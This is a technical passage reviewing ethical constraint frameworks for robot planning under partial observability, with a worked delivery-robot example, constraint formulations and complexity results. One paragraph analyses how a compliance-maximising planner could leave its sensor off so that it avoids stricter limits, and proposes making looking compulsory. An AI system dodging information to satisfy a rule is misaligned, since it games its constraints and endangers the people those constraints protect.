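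Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett found little public scrutiny of these choices two years later, and showed that a planner can cause harm even when its estimates are accurate. In their example, a power company's planner sometimes has to cut power to a neighborhood. It may correctly estimate where shortages will occur, but the shortages may be due to neglected infrastructure in areas where a particular racial group lives. The planner could then keep cutting off the same people while acting optimally under its model.

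### Beyond identical cars

The merging experiment included no cyclists, pedestrians or ambulances, although Nashed and colleagues expect explicit models to be especially valuable when stakeholders have different concerns. All the cars were identical, so a point meant the same for every driver, and the experiment did not address the difficulty of adding up different people's welfare. It also used no real vehicles, and no human participants judged whether the cars behaved fairly.

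*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a more varied test, with 98 simulated dilemmas that can put humans, animals or robots in the path of a trolley. Developers rank several norms, and the benchmark scores how well a policy follows them, giving far more weight to the higher-ranked ones. This makes it possible to compare policies even when none of them follows every norm. But the dilemmas still take place on a grid, and the score depends on the developer's ranking.

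Nashed and colleagues wanted researchers to build complete systems for specific applications, because many poor assumptions become apparent only in a working system. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett explained that this is difficult because researchers can fully evaluate a planner's effects only by deploying it, which is expensive, slow and often unsafe. In 2023 they knew of no ethical decision-making system in real-world use, and of no rigorous empirical research on the harm done by deployed planners of any kind.

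## How can a robot comply when it cannot see its situation fully?

In their ICRA 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues addressed the problem of unreliable sensors. The example and the analysis of constraints below concern this problem in general, not the paper's method or results.

### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability O(o | a, s′) of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Åström first developed the model in 1965, and Cassandra and colleagues later adapted it to problems in AI.

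Since the robot does not know its state, it keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o), summed over s

where P(o) is the overall probability of the observation, given the old belief and the action.

Suppose a delivery robot is about to round a corner, and a person is around it with probability 0.2. The robot's sensor reports a detection 80% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when no one is. It reports a detection on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of trips. A detection raises the probability that someone is there to 0.16/0.24, or about 67%, and no detection lowers it to 0.04/0.76, or about 5%.

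The robot can drive carefully or carelessly. Driving carelessly is faster but carries a penalty of 10 if a person is present. The robot can base its choice only on the sensor reading, so it has four possible policies that do not involve chance.

| When the robot drives carelessly | Share of trips | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 |
| Only after no detection | 76% | 0.4 |
| Only after a detection | 24% | 1.6 |
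| Always | 100% | 2 |

### Rules written for known states

Each of the original frameworks evaluates a policy by what it does in each state. The duties framework is the easiest to adapt, because when a penalty depends on the state, its expected value can be calculated from any belief about the current state. With a tolerance of 1, the robot is allowed to drive carelessly after detecting nothing, but it is not allowed to drive carelessly all the time.

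A strict prohibition is harder to apply under partial observability. If the divine command framework forbids any chance of harming a person, the robot may never drive carelessly, even when its sensor detects no one, because the sensor misses one person in five. Further readings that detect no one lower the probability that someone is there but never bring it to zero. If careful driving also carries some small risk, no policy satisfies the prohibition and the system is unrealizable.

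A developer could instead forbid actions whose chance of harm exceeds some threshold, such as 10%. The robot could then drive carelessly only when it has detected nothing. But the ban would no longer be absolute, and somebody would have to justify the threshold.

The virtue framework permits only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state. Suppose the exemplars are human drivers who slow down when they see a person at the corner and otherwise drive at normal speed. When the robot detects a person, it still can't be sure that one is there. If it may take only actions that the exemplars took in both states, it has no permitted action. If it may take any action that they took in either state, it can drive at normal speed toward someone who is probably there.

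It would be better to compare the robot's actions with those of exemplars who are equally unsure. The developer would need recordings of people driving with obstructed views and an estimate of what those people believed at the time. Recordings of drivers who could see the whole street lack this information.

### Constraints that hold only on average

In the duties framework, Svegliato and colleagues limit the expected penalty. This limit carries over unchanged if the robot's belief before it has observed anything replaces the starting probabilities. But it applies only to the average over everything the robot might later observe, so the expected penalty after a particular observation can exceed it.

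The policy of driving carelessly only after a detection has an expected penalty of 1.6, so it meets a tolerance of 1.7. But this average is low only because detections are uncommon. When the robot accelerates, there is a 67% chance that a person is in front of it, so the expected penalty at that moment is about 6.7.

A planner that only tries to save time would not choose that policy, because it can drive carelessly more often, and with a smaller penalty, when nothing is detected. But it would choose a similar one. With a tolerance of 1.7, the fastest policy allowed drives carelessly whenever nothing is detected and also after about 81% of detections. Even with a tolerance of 1, the fastest policy drives carelessly after three in eight detections, because careless driving when nothing is detected uses only 0.4 of the tolerance.

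This problem also arises when a robot can see its situation fully. In the street example for the original framework, the car could see the crowd perfectly and still sped past it one time in five. Under partial observability, each penalty is itself an average over the states the robot might be in, which makes it harder for a developer to notice that a policy incurs most of its allowed penalty in a few dangerous situations.

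One remedy is to apply the limit again after every possible history of actions and observations, so that the expected remaining penalty never exceeds the tolerance. Researchers call a model with such limits a recursively constrained POMDP. In the example, careless driving after every detection now fails at a tolerance of 1.7, while careless driving after no detection still passes, with an expected penalty of about 0.5. The limit still applies to the overall average, since the start of the trip is one of the histories.

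This is a much stricter requirement, and it can leave the robot with no policy. Suppose that even careful driving past a person carries a penalty of 3. Driving carefully on every trip then has an expected penalty of 0.6, well within a tolerance of 1.7. But after a detection the expected penalty is 2, so no policy passes unless the robot can stop or turn back. The developer learns about a dangerous situation that was not visible in the average, but the system cannot run until somebody changes it.

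Applying the limit after every observation can also give a robot a reason not to look. Suppose using the sensor is optional and the tolerance is 2.5. Without a reading, the chance of a person is 20% and careless driving has an expected penalty of 2, which is within the tolerance. With a reading, the robot has to drive carefully after most detections, so the fastest compliant policy is to leave the sensor off. Under the average constraint, the robot has no such reason, because it can always take a reading and ignore it. A developer who applies the limit after every observation should probably make looking compulsory, or add a duty to look with its own penalty for neglect.

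The robot can also benefit from looking again. Suppose the limit on the expected penalty is 1 after every observation, and the robot has just detected someone. If it waits and its next reading detects no one, the expected penalty of careless driving falls from 6.7 to about 3.1. After a second such reading it is about 0.9, and the robot may go. This calculation assumes that the person does not move and that the sensor's errors are independent. If a parked van blocks the sensor's view, the sensor will miss the same person every time, and a model that treats those readings as independent will make the robot far too confident.

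### Why exact solutions are costly

The original framework's linear program depends on the robot knowing its state. The simpler definition of a POMDP in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) makes it easier to see where the program fails. Each state produces one fixed observation, and states that produce the same observation must offer the same actions. Under this definition, the corner has four states, one for each combination of person or no person and detection or no detection, and the robot observes only the sensor reading.

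If a developer gives these four states to the original program, the solver returns a policy under which the robot drives carelessly when nobody is there and carefully when somebody is. This policy incurs no penalty, and the robot drives carelessly on 80% of trips. But no robot with this sensor can follow the policy, because it requires different actions after identical readings.

To exclude such policies, the developer has to require the same action probabilities in every pair of states s and s′ with the same observation:

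μ(s, a) / μ(s) = μ(s′, a) / μ(s′) for every action a

where μ(s) is the total occupancy of s. Multiplying out the fractions gives products of unknown quantities, so the problem is no longer linear.

One general way around this is to consider only policies that never choose at random. The developer gives each observation o and action a a variable x(o, a), which is 1 if the robot takes that action after that observation and 0 otherwise. Exactly one action per observation gets a 1, and the occupancy measures must satisfy

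μ(s, a) ≤ x(obs(s), a) / (1 − γ)

where obs(s) is the observation in state s and γ is the discount factor. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers accept such programs, although the time they need can grow exponentially with the number of those variables.

This restriction also rules out policies that are careless after three in eight detections. It does not fix the averaging problem, because the policy of being careless only after a detection involves no randomness and still passes at a tolerance of 1.7.

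A policy of this kind also responds only to the latest observation, so it cannot require two clear readings in a row. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* includes strategies with finite memory, which could record the last few readings. More memory permits better policies but makes the program larger.

An exact solution has to cover every history. With two actions and two observations, a robot that makes five decisions has about 2.1 billion policies that do not involve chance. For ten decisions, the number has 308 digits. Good algorithms do not check policies one by one, but the problem remains hard. Planning exactly for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general algorithm. For an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm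 can always determine whether a policy of a given quality exists.

These results describe the worst case, but planning for a robot with one sensor and one corner to round is easy. In its discussion of reinforcement learning, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* cautions that worst-case results alone are not enough to judge whether a method is viable, because much depends on how developers represent the task and what feedback the environment provides.

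Approximation errors matter more when a planner must satisfy a moral constraint. An error in estimating the task reward may make the robot somewhat slower than it could have been, but underestimating the expected penalty can lead the robot to break the moral principle while the solver reports that it complies. A planner that cannot compute the penalty exactly therefore needs an upper bound on it.

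### Other ways to plan with incomplete information

*Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) lets users state their requirements as rules about beliefs and leave some of the numbers unspecified. For the corner, a user might write "drive carelessly if the probability of a person is at most Θ, and otherwise drive carefully". The planner then looks for the best value of Θ.

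Suppose the cost is travel time, and the corner takes three minutes with careful driving and two with careless driving. If Θ is below 5%, the robot always drives carefully and takes three minutes. Between 5% and 67%, it drives carelessly after clear readings and takes 2.24 minutes on average. Above 67%, it always drives carelessly and takes two minutes. Bramblett and Srivastava proved that the expected cost for such rules is always piecewise constant in Θ. This function is not convex, so a method that improves Θ in small steps can get stuck on a flat stretch. But in a task with finitely many steps, the planner only has to compare finitely many ranges of Θ.

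A threshold on a probability is easier to understand and dispute than an expected total of penalties, and it applies each time the robot acts. But a planner that minimizes only travel time will still set Θ above 67% in this example, so a developer with a moral requirement would have to cap Θ.

A robot can also be uncertain about ethics. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* criticizes a rule-based design in which a robot rejects a command if it can prove that obeying would be unsafe. Such a robot cannot reason about conditions missing from its knowledge base, and the paper predicts that a fixed set of principles will sometimes fail in new situations. The paper's alternative is meant to learn and to decide optimally under partial observability, without developers having to specify each norm in advance.

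An ECAS's moral principle is fixed before planning, so developers can inspect it. A system that learns its norms could correct a mistaken one, but nobody can predict exactly which norms it will follow.

*Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints*, published in *AI and Ethics*, also uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error. Learning can handle problems too large for an exact solver. But failing to find a compliant policy this way does not prove that none exists, so developers lose the clear "unrealizable" result that an exact ECAS solver can return.

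More recent work mostly takes other approaches to the problem. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) combines probabilistic reasoning with ethical decision-making and proposes theorems about how such systems should operate, as a foundation for later implementations. Kolker and colleagues plan for uncertain outcomes, but they formalize the problem as a kind of MDP, so their agent knows its current state. Hal, for example, knows that he has no insulin but not whether he will survive the wait for it.

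De Sanctis and colleagues include a robot's belief state in its runtime configuration, along with its sensor readings and mission progress. They call a situation "ethics-critical" if it meets the conditions of at least one ethical rule and the robot can still take corrective action. In an "ethics-disregarding" situation, the robot is behaving unacceptably and cannot recover.

Sensor errors complicate this scheme, because the software can enforce a rule only if it detects that the rule applies. At the corner, a rule triggered by a detection will miss one person in five. A rule triggered by any probability of at least 5% will apply on every trip, since the probability is slightly above 5% even when the sensor detects no one. An ECAS has the same trade-off, but it plans ahead, so it can slow down before the corner to get a second reading.

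Other people's positions and intentions are often the hardest things to observe. Nashed and colleagues use correspondence functions to estimate where other agents are. These functions resemble beliefs, but they depend on the system's own known state and do not change as new observations arrive. If real beliefs replaced them, the planner would have to track every person it models. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes strategic interaction as especially challenging when an agent also has imperfect information about the others' strategies and goals.
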